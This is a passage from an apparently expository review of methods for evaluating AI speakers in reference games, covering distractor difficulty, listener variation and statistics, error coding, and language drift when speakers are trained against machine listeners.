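The fall from 97% to 83% understates how much harder the task became, because the speakers partly compensated. Their messages were almost twice as long with close colours as with far ones, and superlatives such as "the bluest one" appeared in 16.7% of messages in the close condition, compared with 2.2% in the far condition. A speaker that ignored the distractors would not adjust its messages, so listener accuracy should drop more steeply.

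Computer-generated scenes offer similar control with richer pictures. *Grounding Language in Multi-Perspective Referential Communication* (2024) uses a scene generator with two difficulty settings and places the speaker and the listener at different viewpoints in the same scene. Human pairs succeeded 87.6% of the time on average. Photographs have no such settings, so researchers need another way to measure similarity when they want hard sets.

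### Nearest neighbours in an embedding

Researchers usually use an image model to measure how similar two pictures are. The model turns each picture into an embedding, a long list of numbers that can be read as a direction in space. Pictures with similar content tend to get similar directions. Cosine similarity compares two embeddings by the angle between them and is 1 when they point the same way.

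*Discriminability objective for training descriptive captions* (2018) describes how to find hard pairs of images. The researchers first paired each test image with its nearest neighbour in the features of VGG-16, an image classifier. They then ran a captioning model on the images and kept the 1,000 pairs, out of 5,000, whose captions shared the most words. Crowd workers saw each pair with a caption and chose the image that the caption fitted better.

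The second stage makes sure that a plain caption will rarely be enough to identify the target. But it also selects pairs on which one particular captioner fails. This puts a speaker built from a similar captioner at a disadvantage that a human speaker doesn't have, so the gap between them will look larger than it would on pairs chosen some other way.

Dessì, Bevilacqua and colleagues (2023), in *Cross-Domain Image Captioning with Discriminative Finetuning*, trained a captioner to write captions from which a machine listener could pick the target out of 100 images, the other 99 chosen at random. The trained captioner also beat the original one on harder sets, whose distractors were images that software had found or adjacent frames of a video. People, too, were better at telling the target from distractors with the trained captioner's captions than with human-written ones. But the human captions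 were short texts attached to images on the web, such as "digital art selected for the #", and their writers had never seen the distractors. The result therefore doesn't show that the model would beat people who knew which images they had to rule out.

Always taking the nearest neighbours gives only one level of difficulty. Vaduguru and colleagues needed a range of levels for their repeated games, so they sampled distractors at random with a bias towards similar images:

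1. Pick a seed image at random from the photograph collection.
2. Compute the cosine similarity *s* between the seed's embedding and that of every other image, using an image model called SigLIP 2.
3. Divide each similarity by a number τ, called the temperature, and turn the results into probabilities with the softmax function.
4. Draw the three other images from these probabilities, without drawing any image twice.

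The softmax gives image *j* the probability

P(j) = exp(sⱼ/τ) / Σ exp(sₘ/τ)

where the sum runs over all images except the seed. Vaduguru and colleagues used temperatures of 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.05, with 0.01 giving the hardest sets and 0.05 the easiest. Their test set has 15 candidate sets at each temperature.

Suppose one image has a similarity of 0.9 to the seed and another has 0.8. The closer image is e² ≈ 7 times as likely to be drawn at a temperature of 0.05, and e¹⁰ ≈ 22,000 times as likely at 0.01. The size of the collection matters too. If it held one image at 0.9 and 1,000 images at 0.6, the close image would be about 400 times as likely as any single one of the others at 0.05, but most draws would still pick one of the thousand. At 0.01, practically every draw would pick the close image.

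Temperatures can therefore be compared only within the same image collection and image model. For tangrams, Vaduguru and colleagues used a different image model and temperatures from 0.125 to 1, but tested only on sets at 0.125 and 0.25. A tangram set at 0.125 isn't necessarily easier than a photograph set at 0.05, even though its temperature is higher.

### Similar for the model or for people?

Similarity in one image model's embedding may not match what people see as similar. Two beach scenes can have nearly the same embedding even though one has a dog in the foreground that a person would mention first. Two faces can have different embeddings because of the lighting and still be hard for a stranger to tell apart in words. If the speaker's vision system learned from similar data, it may confuse the same images that the embedding places close together, which would make sets built from that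 embedding harder for the model than for a human speaker.

There is evidence, though only from models playing the listener, that a game that is harder for models can be easier for people. *Are Multimodal Large Language Models Pragmatically Competent Listeners* (Junker, Ali and colleagues, 2025) compared the colour patches with a harder-looking game in which each candidate is a 3×3 grid of colours. Both games have far, split and close conditions based on colour distance. In the close condition, human listeners got 83.3% right with patches and 89.8% with grids, while Qwen2-VL-72B, a large open model, got 80.3% with patches and 63.2% with grids. When a description mentioned a position such as "left", the models tended to choose the grid on the left, even if the speaker had meant the left side of a grid. People could ask questions, while the models only read the finished chats, but that was true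 of both games, so it can't easily explain why people did better with grids and the model did worse.

Wright and Suhr's data show a similar reversal with photographs. Given human-written descriptions, human listeners were less accurate on the RefOI photographs with several similar objects than on the others (84.8% against 93.5%), while a machine listener, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, was more accurate on them (92.9% against 80.4%). Some of the reversal may come from the scoring, because the machine had to draw a box that overlapped the target's box by more than half, which is a stricter test than the humans' click.

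The objection barely affects a comparison between two speakers on the same sets, as long as neither shares its vision system with the embedding. It matters more for claims about how hard a set is or how far a model is from people. Researchers can check the measure by having people describe the same targets to other people. If accuracy falls steadily as the nominal difficulty rises, as Monroe and colleagues found, the measure reflects something that affects human listeners.

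### Photographs with look-alikes

In RefOI, the photographs that Ma and colleagues collected, the look-alikes come from the scene itself. The dataset covers 50 kinds of object, such as taxis, penguins and cookies. For each kind, Ma and colleagues aimed for ten photographs with a single object of that kind and 20 with more than one. Nine people acted as listeners. Their accuracy, with the default prompt for the models, was:

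| Speaker | Only object of its kind | Several of its kind | Drop, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-7B | 81.5% | 18.6% | 62.9 |
| MiniCPM-V | 82.7% | 26.5% | 56.2 |
| LLaVA-34B | 81.1% | 29.4% | 51.7 |
| XComposer | 81.7% | 37.6% | 44.1 |
| GPT-4o | 83.3% | 48.1% | 35.2 |
| People, written | 91.3% | 88.3% | 3.0 |
| People, spoken | 93.5% | 91.7% | 1.8 |

The models could recognise and name the objects, or they would have failed in the first column too. They had trouble telling an object apart from others like it. For one photograph with more than one yellow cupcake, a person wrote "The farther yellow cake", while GPT-4o described the frosting, the sugar leaves and the sprinkles on the base, which may well have fitted the neighbouring cupcake too.

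Ma and colleagues name two failures besides ambiguity. The models added details that did nothing to identify the target, and they described colour and shape where people usually gave a position. To study word choice in a controlled setting, Ma and colleagues drew 625 simple pictures of two objects, varying the second object's size, shade, roundness and position in five steps each. As a difference became more obvious, people became much more likely to choose the word for it, while the choices of three LLaVA models barely changed. The experiment measured preferences between four fixed phrases, not whether a listener could find the object, but its results fit the pattern in the photographs. A speaker that doesn't pick out the most obvious difference will often mention something the distractors share.

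GPT-4o's overall accuracy of 59.8% depends on the mix of photographs, two thirds of which contain look-alikes. If only half did, accuracy with the same descriptions would have been 65.7%.

The size of an improvement also depends on the share of photographs with look-alikes. Adding "Think step by step" to the brief prompt raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 37.4% to 55.0% on photographs with look-alikes, but only from 80.7% to 87.0% on the others. These models all date from 2024 or earlier, and look-alikes may reduce the accuracy of later ones much less.

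### Ceilings and floors

On photographs without look-alikes, the five models in the table score between 81.1% and 83.3%, a difference that could be due to chance with about 490 photographs per model. On photographs with look-alikes, the best model scores more than twice as high as the worst. Testing only on photographs without look-alikes would have made LLaVA-7B seem about as good a speaker as GPT-4o.

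This is a ceiling effect, in which a test is so easy that good and mediocre speakers get nearly the same score. The ceiling can be well below 100%, because listeners misclick and some targets are hard for anyone to describe. In the colour game, people reached only 97% in the far condition, so a new speaker has almost no room to show that it is better than an average one.

Researchers cannot use very hard sets to tell a decent context-blind speaker from one that writes nonsense. When two scenes differ in one small object, both speakers score 50%, which is chance. The most informative sets are those on which the speakers being compared score between chance and the human level.

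### Elimination when items run out

A candidate set can also become easier as a game goes on. In the games that Vaduguru and colleagues ran, each of the four images was the target exactly once in every block of four trials, and listeners saw the correct answer after each guess. A listener who noticed this could eliminate the images that had already been targets. Without reading the descriptions, she would be right with probability 1/4, 1/3, 1/2 and 1 in the four trials of a block. That averages 52%, about twice the nominal chance level of 25%.

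Few listeners will track this perfectly, and nothing suggests that those in the study did. But elimination also helps listeners who understand only part of a description, so it raises a weak speaker's score the most. If listeners learn the rule gradually, their accuracy will rise from block to block even if the speaker doesn't improve. The rule alone probably doesn't explain listeners' improvement with the main model, because a comparison speaker that had learned only from success was accurate from the start and did not improve over the game.

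Researchers can avoid the problem by drawing each target independently, though some images will then come up more often than others. They can also add spare images that are never targets. With twelve targets and no spares, a guesser who rules out every past target and picks at random from the rest will average 26%. With four spares, the guesser still has five images to choose from in the last round, and the average falls to 11%.

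### Reporting a difficulty curve

A single accuracy depends on the mixture of easy and hard sets, so it is more useful to report each speaker's accuracy at several levels of difficulty. Andreas and Klein's table of accuracy by number of differences is an early example. Results in this form show whether a speaker is better everywhere or only on easy sets, and they let readers compute the average for a different mixture.

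*Colors in Context* makes it easy to compare scores across distractor conditions because its far, split and close conditions are built in. *Reference Games as a Testbed for the Alignment of Model Uncertainty* (2026) uses the same conditions in the colour-grid game to test when GPT-5-mini and two Qwen models, as listeners, ask for clarification. Scores on the sets that Vaduguru and colleagues built could similarly be plotted across five temperatures.

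The curve should include a human speaker's results at each level as well as the model's. Without them, a drop from 90% to 60% could mean that the model fails to adapt to the distractors, or that the hard sets contain images nobody could describe. In RefOI, human accuracy falls by three points or less, which rules out the second explanation.

A curve also takes more data than an average. If two speakers have accuracies around 75%, estimating the difference between them with a margin of ten points either way takes roughly 145 trials per speaker at each level, and a margin of five points takes almost 580. With five levels and two speakers, the five-point margin takes about 5,800 trials, even if every trial is independent.

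## How much do listeners differ, and how should a study allow for it?

Trials are rarely independent, because the same listener usually answers many of them. If some people are much better at the game than others, 20 answers from one person give less information about a speaker than one answer from each of 20 people. The gap grows as listeners differ more, and how much they differ depends heavily on how clear the descriptions are.

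### How far listeners differ

Differences between listeners are easiest to see in a very simple game. *Sources of individual variability in a pragmatic reference game* (Mayn and Demberg, 2026) analysed the choices of 254 listeners, who each saw three coloured shapes and a message that an earlier participant had supposedly sent. The message was a single symbol meaning red, green, circle or triangle. The listeners knew that speakers had no symbol for blue or square.

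In the simple trials, the message might be "red" and the shapes a red square, a red triangle and a blue circle. The square is the better guess, because "red" was the only way to refer to it, while a speaker who meant the triangle could have sent "triangle". In the complex trials, which needed more thought, the shapes might be a red circle, a red triangle and a blue circle. "Red" then most likely means the red circle, because a speaker who meant the red triangle could have sent "triangle". That inference works only if the listener expects the speaker to avoid ambiguity. In a third kind of trial, two of the objects were identical and listeners could only guess between them.

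The table gives the average accuracy and the standard deviation, roughly how far a typical listener was from the average. The last column gives the standard deviation that luck alone would produce if all listeners were equally good, which is √(p(1 − p)/n) for accuracy *p* over *n* trials.

| Trials | Average accuracy | Standard deviation across listeners | Expected from luck alone |
|---|---|---|---|
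| Simple (12 per listener) | 72% | 27 points | 13 points |
| Complex (12 per listener) | 62% | 21 points | 14 points |
| Two identical objects (9 per listener) | 50% | 17 points | 17 points |

When the objects were identical, listeners' accuracy varied exactly as much as random guessing would produce. In the simple trials, the spread was twice what chance would produce. After removing the variation due to chance, listeners still differed by about 24 points in the simple trials and about 16 points in the complex trials.

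When the message fitted only one object, the same people averaged 99%, with a standard deviation of 3 points, so listeners who differed greatly on ambiguous messages barely differed on clear ones. AI speakers often write ambiguous descriptions when the distractors look like the target, so their scores can depend considerably on who is listening. The exact figures won't carry over to sentences about photographs, because Mayn and Demberg used symbols and made many of the messages ambiguous on purpose.

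*Reasoning in Reference Games* (Franke and Degen, 2016) had earlier tested people on a similar game with pictures of monsters and robots. A model with several types of listener predicted people's choices better than a model with one type. The first type guesses between the objects that literally fit the message, the second solves only the simple trials, and the third solves both kinds. Franke and Degen's estimated shares were 30%, 56% and 14%, while Mayn and Demberg's listeners fell into the same groups at about 34%, 26% and 40%, according to *The Role of Reinforcement Learning in Pragmatic Reasoning Tasks* (Duff, Mayn and Demberg, 2026). Part of the gap may come from the pictures, because Mayn and Demberg had found that some people picked the right monster or robot because it superficially resembled the message. A study's mix of listeners may therefore depend on its materials as well as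 its participants.

### Ability, effort and misunderstanding

Mayn and Demberg also gave 167 of their listeners tests of reasoning, working memory and Theory of Mind, which is the ability to work out what other people think or know. Listeners with higher scores for reasoning and Theory of Mind found the target more often. There was no evidence that working memory mattered.

Some of what looks like ability may be persistence. Duff and colleagues suggest that listeners start with an easy strategy, such as guessing between the objects that fit, and try a harder one only if the easy one keeps failing. In a new experiment with 149 people, those who were more persistent on a separate measure also did better in the reference game. In online studies that pay a flat fee, listeners earn more per hour by guessing quickly, so a bonus for correct answers gives them a reason to keep thinking.

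Attention checks don't catch people who pay attention but misunderstand the rules. Only eight of Mayn and Demberg's 300 recruits failed the easy trials. At the end, the researchers asked everyone to explain two of their choices and found that 23 of the remaining 292 had misread the instructions and thought that a speaker without a symbol for "square" could never mean a square. Another 15 had chosen whichever object did *not* match the message. Mayn and Demberg excluded both groups. Including them would have lowered the average for simple trials from 72% to roughly 65%.

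Better instructions can prevent some listener errors. *Why are listeners sometimes (but not always) egocentric?* reports two experiments on whether listeners take the speaker's point of view into account. Listeners did much better after seeing a worked example of the reasoning, and a direct prompt to use the speaker's perspective also helped. Two studies of the same speaker could therefore get different scores just because one had better instructions.

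### Learning, familiarity with AI and recruitment

Listeners may also change during a session. In Mayn and Demberg's game, which gave no feedback, accuracy on simple trials stayed near 70% throughout, and the overall effect of practice was very small. Duff and colleagues gave feedback, and very few of their listeners chose the object that didn't match. Researchers can randomise the order of trials so that learning doesn't favour one speaker, and include the trial number in the analysis to see whether it matters.

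The effect of familiarity with AI is harder to isolate. Someone who reads chatbot answers every day may know which details to skip in a long description. Researchers can ask listeners how often they use AI models, but frequent users may also be younger or better educated, so a difference between them and other listeners could have several causes. Beliefs about the speaker can also matter. In an earlier study by Mayn and Demberg, people who knew that a simple program had chosen the messages took them literally.

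The people a study recruits determine which of these differences it can detect. To get a wide range of participants, Mayn and Demberg recruited 100 people with a university degree, 100 who were studying for one and 100 with no education beyond high school. Many studies of AI speakers admit only experienced online workers with excellent records. Their scores measure how well those workers understand the speaker, and other users may do worse.

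If a study records listeners' relevant characteristics, researchers can reweight the results to match the people who will use the AI. Suppose listeners with a degree score 80% and others 70%, and each group makes up half of the sample, so the average is 75%. If only a third of the AI's users will have a degree, a better estimate of the users' average is 73.3%. This works only if the sample includes enough people from each group.

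### Listeners who lack the speaker's knowledge

A description can be clear to one listener and meaningless to another. Suppose a speaker describes one of three birds as "the hoopoe". If 40% of listeners know what a hoopoe looks like and the others guess, accuracy will be 40% + 60%/3 = 60%. A speaker whose descriptions were slightly vague for everyone could also score 60%, but would need a different remedy.

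People often adjust their descriptions to what the listener is likely to know. *Adjustment of speaker's referential expressions to an addressee's likely knowledge* cites evidence that they do so with children, close friends and people with a foreign accent. Several groups have tried to build models that do the same. So far, the listeners in these experiments have mostly been models too, because researchers can control exactly what a model has learned.

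In *Modeling Conceptual Understanding in Image Reference Games*, Corona, Alaniz and Akata (2019) simulated listeners who each understood some visual attributes but not others. A listener might be bad at colours and guess whenever the speaker named one. The speaker named a single attribute to distinguish two images, saw whether the listener chose correctly, and updated its record of that listener. The best speakers needed no more than 20 practice games to work out which attributes a new listener misunderstood, and were at least five times faster than a speaker that tried attributes at random during practice.

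In *She adapts to her student*, Greco, Bagade and colleagues (2023) trained an "expert" speaker on a full collection of captioned photographs. They trained a "layman" listener on the same collection minus one kind of object from each of 11 categories, so it might know carrots but not broccoli. Choosing among four images, the layman found the target about 57% of the time when the speaker did not adapt, compared with about 62% for a listener trained on the full collection.

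The adaptive speakers remembered which image the listener had wrongly chosen, and the next time they described the same target, they distinguished it from that image. This raised accuracy when the pair played ten rounds with the same four images. But when the speakers kept adapting across six different sets of images from one category, they all did worse than the speaker that never adapted. Greco and colleagues attribute this to catastrophic forgetting, in which a neural network loses old skills as it learns new ones. Even some successful descriptions mentioned objects that weren't in the picture.

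The speaker in *Speaking the Language of Your Listener* (Takmaz and colleagues, 2023) adapts before it sends a description. Its listeners each learned about only one subject, such as food or vehicles, and had to pick the target from six photographs. The speaker works as follows:

1. It drafts a description of the target.
2. A second model, which has learned to imitate this type of listener, predicts which photograph the listener will choose.
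3. If the prediction is wrong, the system adjusts the internal state from which the speaker generates its text, and the speaker writes a new draft.
4. The loop ends when the second model predicts success or the speaker runs out of attempts.

Takmaz and colleagues compared this speaker with one that made no predictions and another that predicted the choices of a general listener who knew all the subjects. A listener who guessed at random would be right 16.7% of the time.

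| Speaker | Photographs on the listener's subject | Photographs on other subjects |
|---|---|---|
| No prediction | 52.3% | 19.1% |
| Predicts a general listener | 65.1% | 19.1% |
| Predicts this type of listener | 71.8% | 26.7% |

A speaker that modeled a general listener did much better on familiar subjects but no better on unfamiliar ones. Only the speaker that modeled the particular listener improved on unfamiliar subjects, and it was still far from reliable, with its score, corrected for chance, rising from about 3% to 12%.

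The gains may not carry over to people. Given a picture of a salad and a listener that knew only indoor scenes, the speaker produced "must bookshelves in the salad?" Takmaz and colleagues acknowledge that human listeners may not understand such descriptions. They also told the speaker which type of listener it had, whereas an AI talking to a stranger would have to work that out.

### What repeated listeners do to the margin of error

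Suppose that 60 listeners each judge 20 descriptions from one speaker and pick the target in 75% of the 1,200 trials. If the trials were independent, the standard error would be

√(0.75 × 0.25 / 1,200) = 0.0125

A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, which is about 2.5 points.

That interval is too narrow if listeners differ. The within-listener correlation, written ρ, measures how alike two answers from the same person are. It is 0 if one answer tells nothing about the next, and 1 if each listener gets everything right or everything wrong. The variance of the average then grows by a factor called the design effect:

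design effect = 1 + (m − 1) · ρ

Here *m* is the number of trials per listener. With ρ = 0.10, the design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.10 = 2.9. The interval widens by a factor of √2.9, or about 1.7, to 4.2 percentage points either way. The 1,200 trials give as much information as 414 independent ones.

Even a correlation of 0.10 means that the listeners' true accuracies have a standard deviation of about 14 points. Applying the same formula in reverse to Mayn and Demberg's figures gives correlations of about 0.11 for the complex trials and 0.30 for the simple ones. With ρ = 0.30, the interval in the example would be 6.3 points either way.

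Adding trials from the same listeners narrows the interval only slightly. If the 60 listeners judged 40 descriptions each, it would shrink from 4.2 to 3.8 points, and no number of trials could bring it below 3.5. With 120 listeners judging 20 each, the total number of trials would be the same, but the interval would be about 3 points.

### Why the analysis needs both listeners and items

Items differ too. An item here is a target together with its distractors, and some targets are hard for any speaker to describe. If a study uses few items, an unusually easy or hard selection will shift the score, however many people take part. With *L* listeners, *T* items and *N* trials in a balanced design, the variance of the average accuracy is approximately

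p(1 − p) · [ρ_L/L + ρ_T/T + (1 − ρ_L − ρ_T)/N]

where ρ_L is the correlation between answers from the same listener and ρ_T the correlation between answers about the same item. Suppose that both are 0.10. If the 60 listeners judge 400 items between them, with three listeners per item, the interval is 4.3 points either way. If all of them judge the same 20 items, it is 7.3 points, although the number of trials hasn't changed.

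Herbert Clark, one of the psychologists behind the 1986 tangram study, argued in 1973 that language researchers were testing whether their results would hold for new participants, but not whether they would hold for words other than the few in their experiments. A result could therefore be statistically significant and still depend on the particular words they had picked.

The standard solution is now a mixed model, which estimates variation among listeners and variation among items at the same time. *Mixed-effects modeling with crossed random effects for subjects and items* (Baayen, Davidson and Bates, 2008) introduced the method to many psychologists and used simulations to show its advantages over older approaches, such as analysing participants and items separately. "Crossed" means that each listener responds to many items and many listeners respond to each item. *Examples of mixed-effects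 modeling with crossed random effects and with binomial data* (2008) also covers data in which every answer is either right or wrong.

For two speakers, the model can be written as

log(p / (1 − p)) = β₀ + β₁·s + uᵢ + wⱼ

Here *p* is the probability that listener *i* picks the target of item *j*, and *s* is 0 for the first speaker and 1 for the second. The left-hand side is the log-odds of success, which, unlike a probability, is not limited to values between 0 and 1. β₁ is the difference between the speakers in log-odds. The term uᵢ measures how far listener *i* is above or below average, and wⱼ measures how easy item *j* is. The model assumes that both come from normal distributions centred on zero and estimates the width of each distribution.

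If β₀ is 1.1, an average listener has a 75% chance of success with the first speaker on an average item. A listener with uᵢ = 1 has an 89% chance, and one with uᵢ = −1 has a 52% chance. The average over all listeners is below 75%, because weak listeners lose more than strong ones gain. If *u* and *w* both have a standard deviation of 1, the average over listeners and items is about 70%. Researchers should therefore convert the model's estimates into this kind of average before comparing them with a raw score.

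The basic model assumes that the gap between the speakers, in log-odds, is the same for every listener and item. That is rarely true, since a model may describe one photograph well and the next one badly. The remedy is to let the gap vary as well. In the notation of brms, the software package that Mayn and Demberg used, this is

`correct ~ speaker + (1 + speaker | listener) + (1 + speaker | item)`

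Mayn and Demberg's model allows for differences between listeners and in the difficulty of items, and lets the effects of trial type and practice differ between listeners. In the tangram study by Ji and colleagues, two people played each game, so their model gives each pair, rather than each listener, its own starting level and rate of improvement. They describe no term for individual tangrams.

### Giving each listener both speakers

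If each speaker has its own group of listeners, one group may be better at the game. In the example with 60 listeners and ρ = 0.10, suppose each speaker has 30 listeners and both speakers score about 75%. The 95% margin of error on the difference between their scores is then ±8.3 percentage points.

If all 60 listeners judge ten descriptions from each speaker instead, a strong listener raises both scores equally and the effect cancels out. The margin falls to 4.6 points for the same number of trials. Matching that with separate groups would take more than three times as many listeners. These figures leave out differences between items, which also largely cancel if both speakers describe the same targets.

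The calculation assumes that the gap between the two speakers is the same for every listener. If long descriptions help native English speakers but confuse learners, part of the listener variation remains, and the model has to let the gap vary by listener, as described above.

### What a majority vote measures

Scoring each description by a majority of three listeners doesn't always raise the score, because the effect depends on how clarity varies across the descriptions. The table shows three invented speakers, each with a listener accuracy of 75%.

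| Speaker's descriptions | Single listener | Majority of three | All three agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each is understood by 75% of people | 75% | 84% | 44% |
| Half are always understood, half are coin flips | 75% | 75% | 63% |
| Three quarters are always understood, the rest never | 75% | 75% | 100% |

For the first speaker, a majority of three listeners succeeds with probability 0.75³ + 3 × 0.75² × 0.25 = 0.84. For the second, the vote doesn't help when each listener has a 50% chance of being right, because the majority is then also right half the time. Voting lowers the score for descriptions that fewer than half of listeners understand.

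Majority voting can also reverse a ranking. A speaker whose descriptions are each understood by 70% of people scores 78% by majority vote of three listeners. Another speaker, with 72% of its descriptions always understood and the rest never understood, stays at 72%. The next listener is more likely to understand the second speaker, but the vote ranks it lower. The single-listener score directly measures how often a user will understand the AI.

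In the study by Wright and Suhr, all three listeners agreed on 77.4% of the descriptions. If that means all three clicked the target or all three missed it, scoring by majority vote instead of averaging the three results could have changed the overall score by at most 7.5 percentage points. The two methods give the same score when all three listeners agree, and they differ by a third of a point on each of the other 22.6% of descriptions (22.6/3 = 7.5).

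If the published scores are averages over single clicks rather than majority votes, the agreement rate also shows how much the descriptions varied in clarity. Average accuracy across the ten speakers was about 79%, and if all the descriptions had been equally clear, three listeners would have agreed only 50% of the time. The observed rate implies a correlation of about 0.55 between answers to the same description, so the 2,400 clicks per speaker gave an average about as precise as roughly 1,100 independent clicks would have. Collecting one click on each of 2,400 descriptions would give a more precise average, but several clicks per description help a researcher find out why a description failed.

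### Was it the speaker or the listener?

Corona and colleagues point out that a listener who picks wrongly may have misunderstood the game, the language or the concept that the speaker used. They ruled out the first two in their simulation by making every listener play sensibly and receive every message intact. Studies with people have to separate the causes afterwards, and collecting repeated judgements of the same description is a good start.

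Even careful listeners sometimes click on the wrong object. Suppose each listener does so independently 5% of the time when a description is perfectly clear. With three listeners per description, at least one would choose wrongly for about 14% of clear descriptions, so a single error is weak evidence that the description is unclear. All three would choose wrongly for only one clear description in 8,000, so when all three do, the description is probably unclear.

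Three misses could also mean that the target is tiny or hidden behind something. If other listeners find the same target from a person's description, the AI's description was probably the problem. If they also miss it, the target may be hard for anyone to describe. People's descriptions don't set a strict upper limit, though, since a person can describe an easy target badly and a model can sometimes do better.

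The next step is to read the failed descriptions and sort them. For a target that is a red mug with white spots, next to a plain red mug, there are three main possibilities:

- **Ambiguous:** "the red mug" is true of the target but also fits the distractor.
- **False:** "the blue mug with spots" says something untrue about the target.
- **Misread:** "the spotted mug" is true and fits only the target, but the listener clicked on the plain one.

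A misreading can be partly the speaker's fault, because an unusual word or a tangled sentence makes mistakes more likely. Researchers can check for this by comparing how often the same listeners misread each speaker's accurate descriptions. If they misread one speaker much more often than the others, that speaker's wording is probably hard to follow.

The people doing the sorting should not know which speaker wrote what, and at least two of them should work independently. Mayn and Demberg did something similar with their listeners' explanations. Two people labelled each one, and their agreement was 0.76 on Cohen's kappa, which is

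κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Two coders who agree on 85% of cases and would agree on 40% by chance have a kappa of 0.75. Mayn and Demberg's coders then discussed the cases they disagreed on and marked those they couldn't settle as unclear.

Researchers who code failed trials for ambiguity should also code a sample of the successful ones. When a description fits two objects equally well, a listener who guesses will be right half the time, so only about half of the ambiguous descriptions lead to failures. If 20% of trials fail because of ambiguity, the speaker may have given ambiguous descriptions in 40% of trials.

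Listeners can help identify why descriptions fail. When Ma and colleagues let people report that several objects matched, listeners did so in about 60% of the trials where GPT-4o's descriptions failed under the default prompt, which suggests that ambiguity was the main problem. Wright and Suhr had descriptions of 50 targets checked for redundant, ambiguous and misleading wording, and found that training on predicted gaze made the speaker's descriptions less redundant but more often ambiguous. Fifty examples are enough to reveal a common fault, but an estimate of 50% from a sample that small has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points either way.

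## Can a machine listener stand in for a human one?

Collecting clicks from people is slow and costs money, so many researchers have a model play the listener instead. Some use machine listeners only to score finished speakers, and others use them to train speakers.

Training needs far more feedback than people can easily give. When Dessì and colleagues trained their captioner on pictures from the web, it wrote about 5.6 million captions, and a listener had to respond to each one. Wright and Suhr paid human listeners about five cents a click, and each click took about nine seconds. At those rates, 5.6 million clicks would cost about $280,000 and take about 14,000 hours, not counting the time needed to look through 100 candidate images for each caption.

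A machine listener can also give a more detailed signal than a click. Dessì and colleagues used CLIP, an OpenAI model that scores how well a text fits an image. If mⱼ is the score for the caption and image *j*, the captioner's reward is

R = log( exp(mₜ) / Σ exp(mⱼ) )

where *t* is the target and the sum runs over all 100 images. The fraction is the probability that the listener gives to the target. A caption that raises this probability from 20% to 40% raises the reward from −1.6 to −0.9, even if the listener still prefers another image. Training then makes captions with higher rewards more likely.

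The risk is that the speaker learns whatever raises the score, including wording that only this listener understands. Researchers call this language drift.

### How a speaker drifts away from English

Lazaridou, Peysakhovich and Baroni (2016), in *Multi-Agent Cooperation and the Emergence of (Natural) Language*, trained pairs of small networks that began without any words. The speaker saw two pictures, knew which was the target, and sent one symbol from a list of 10 or 100. The listener saw the same pictures in random order and chose one. Both networks earned a point if the choice was right. Every pair reached 99% or 100% accuracy, and some used only two symbols, although the pictures showed 463 kinds of object.

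To make the symbols readable, the researchers alternated the game with a labelling task that taught the speaker 100 ordinary nouns. They then had people play the listener. Each person saw the speaker's word and two objects from photographs, and picked the object that fitted the word better. Ten people judged each of 298 pairs, and they chose the target 68% of the time, when chance was 50%. The machine listener had been right on all 298 because the researchers had kept only pairs on which it succeeded.

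The speaker's words often fit the targets only loosely. It used "dolphin" for a piece of sea, which all ten people understood, and "fence" for a patch of land, which eight understood. People had used any of the 100 nouns to describe the target or distractor in only 8% of the pairs, so the speaker usually had no exact word available. A score of 68% is reasonable under those conditions, but it is far below the machine's perfect score.

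In *Multi-agent Communication meets Natural Language*, Lazaridou, Potapenko and Tieleman (2020) compared machine and human listeners more directly. Their speakers described one of two similar cartoon scenes. A "joint" listener learned alongside each speaker, while a "fixed" listener had learned from human-written captions beforehand and did not change. People also made 400 judgements of each speaker's descriptions.

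| Speaker | Joint listener | Fixed listener | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invents its own code | 98% | not tested | 50% |
| Ordinary captioner | 77% | 73% | 78% |
| Captioner retrained only for success in the game | 82% | 63% | 62% |
| Captioner trained on the game and on human captions together | 94% | 71% | 71% |
| Unchanged captioner, with a second network choosing among 20 of its captions | 83% | 84% | 86% |

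The speaker with its own code scored highest with its partner and lowest with people, who could only guess. Across the 13 speakers in the study that were scored by all three kinds of listener, the fixed listener's scores correlated with people's at 0.84, and the joint listeners' at −0.19. Joint listeners' scores therefore gave almost no indication of how well people would understand a speaker.

Lazaridou and colleagues found that the language had drifted in several ways. In some cases the grammar collapsed, as when the captioner retrained only for success produced "it is camping camping". In others a word changed its meaning, as when a speaker used "tree" for the ground. Anyone who reads the descriptions can see these problems.

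Another kind of drift is harder to spot because every message is fluent and true. In one experiment, the speaker could only choose among captions that people had written for the target. For one pair of scenes it chose "Mike has a hat", which was true of both. The joint listener still picked the target, because the two networks had developed an extra meaning for the sentence that people had no way of knowing. When the researchers let more parts of the networks adapt to each other, the joint listener's accuracy rose from 88% to 92% and then 96%, while people's fell from 92% to 90% and then 88%. The fall is about as large as the margin of error, but the widening gap is what drift would produce.

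Freezing the listener prevents the two networks from inventing a code together, so Lazaridou and colleagues retrained four of their speakers against a frozen listener. The listener's accuracy rose by about seven points on average, while people's accuracy rose by about two and fell for one speaker. During this retraining, a speaker can still learn the frozen listener's quirks.

### Listeners that are too confident

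Wang, White and colleagues (2021), in *Calibrate your listeners! Robust communication-based training for pragmatic speakers*, traced this problem to overconfidence. Their speakers described one of three pictures of coloured shapes. The listeners had learned from captions such as "blue circle" and did not change while the speakers trained.

One speaker could use only the 15 tokens (words or pieces of words) that appear in those captions, and another could use 51,000. On new games, the speaker with the larger vocabulary succeeded 94% of the time with the listener it had trained against, but only 36% of the time with a different listener, where chance was 33%. Only 1% of its tokens came from the original captions. The speaker with 15 tokens did much better with a different listener, succeeding 80% of the time, compared with 90% with the listener it had trained against.

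A good listener should have low confidence in its answer when a message is unlike anything it has seen. This listener was almost certain of its answer even when the message was nonsense, so the speaker could get a high reward with nonsense that happened to make the listener pick the right picture.

Wang and colleagues replaced the single listener with a group and averaged its predictions:

L(t | u) = (1/n) · Σ Lʲ(t | u)

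Here *u* is the message, *t* the target and *n* the number of listeners. If one listener gives the target a probability of 0.99 after a nonsense message and two others each give it 0.005, the average is 0.33. The reward then drops from about 0 to −1.1, so the speaker gains nothing from the message. Real descriptions still get a high reward because all the listeners understand them.

As the group grew to 30, the gap between the training listeners and new ones narrowed, and the share of tokens from the original captions rose from 1% to 48%. Another method, which needed less computation, used a single listener and varied its predictions by switching off random parts of its network, but this did not help. Nobody tested the messages on people, and about half the tokens came from outside the captions. The study therefore shows that wording can carry over to other machines, but not that people would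 understand it.

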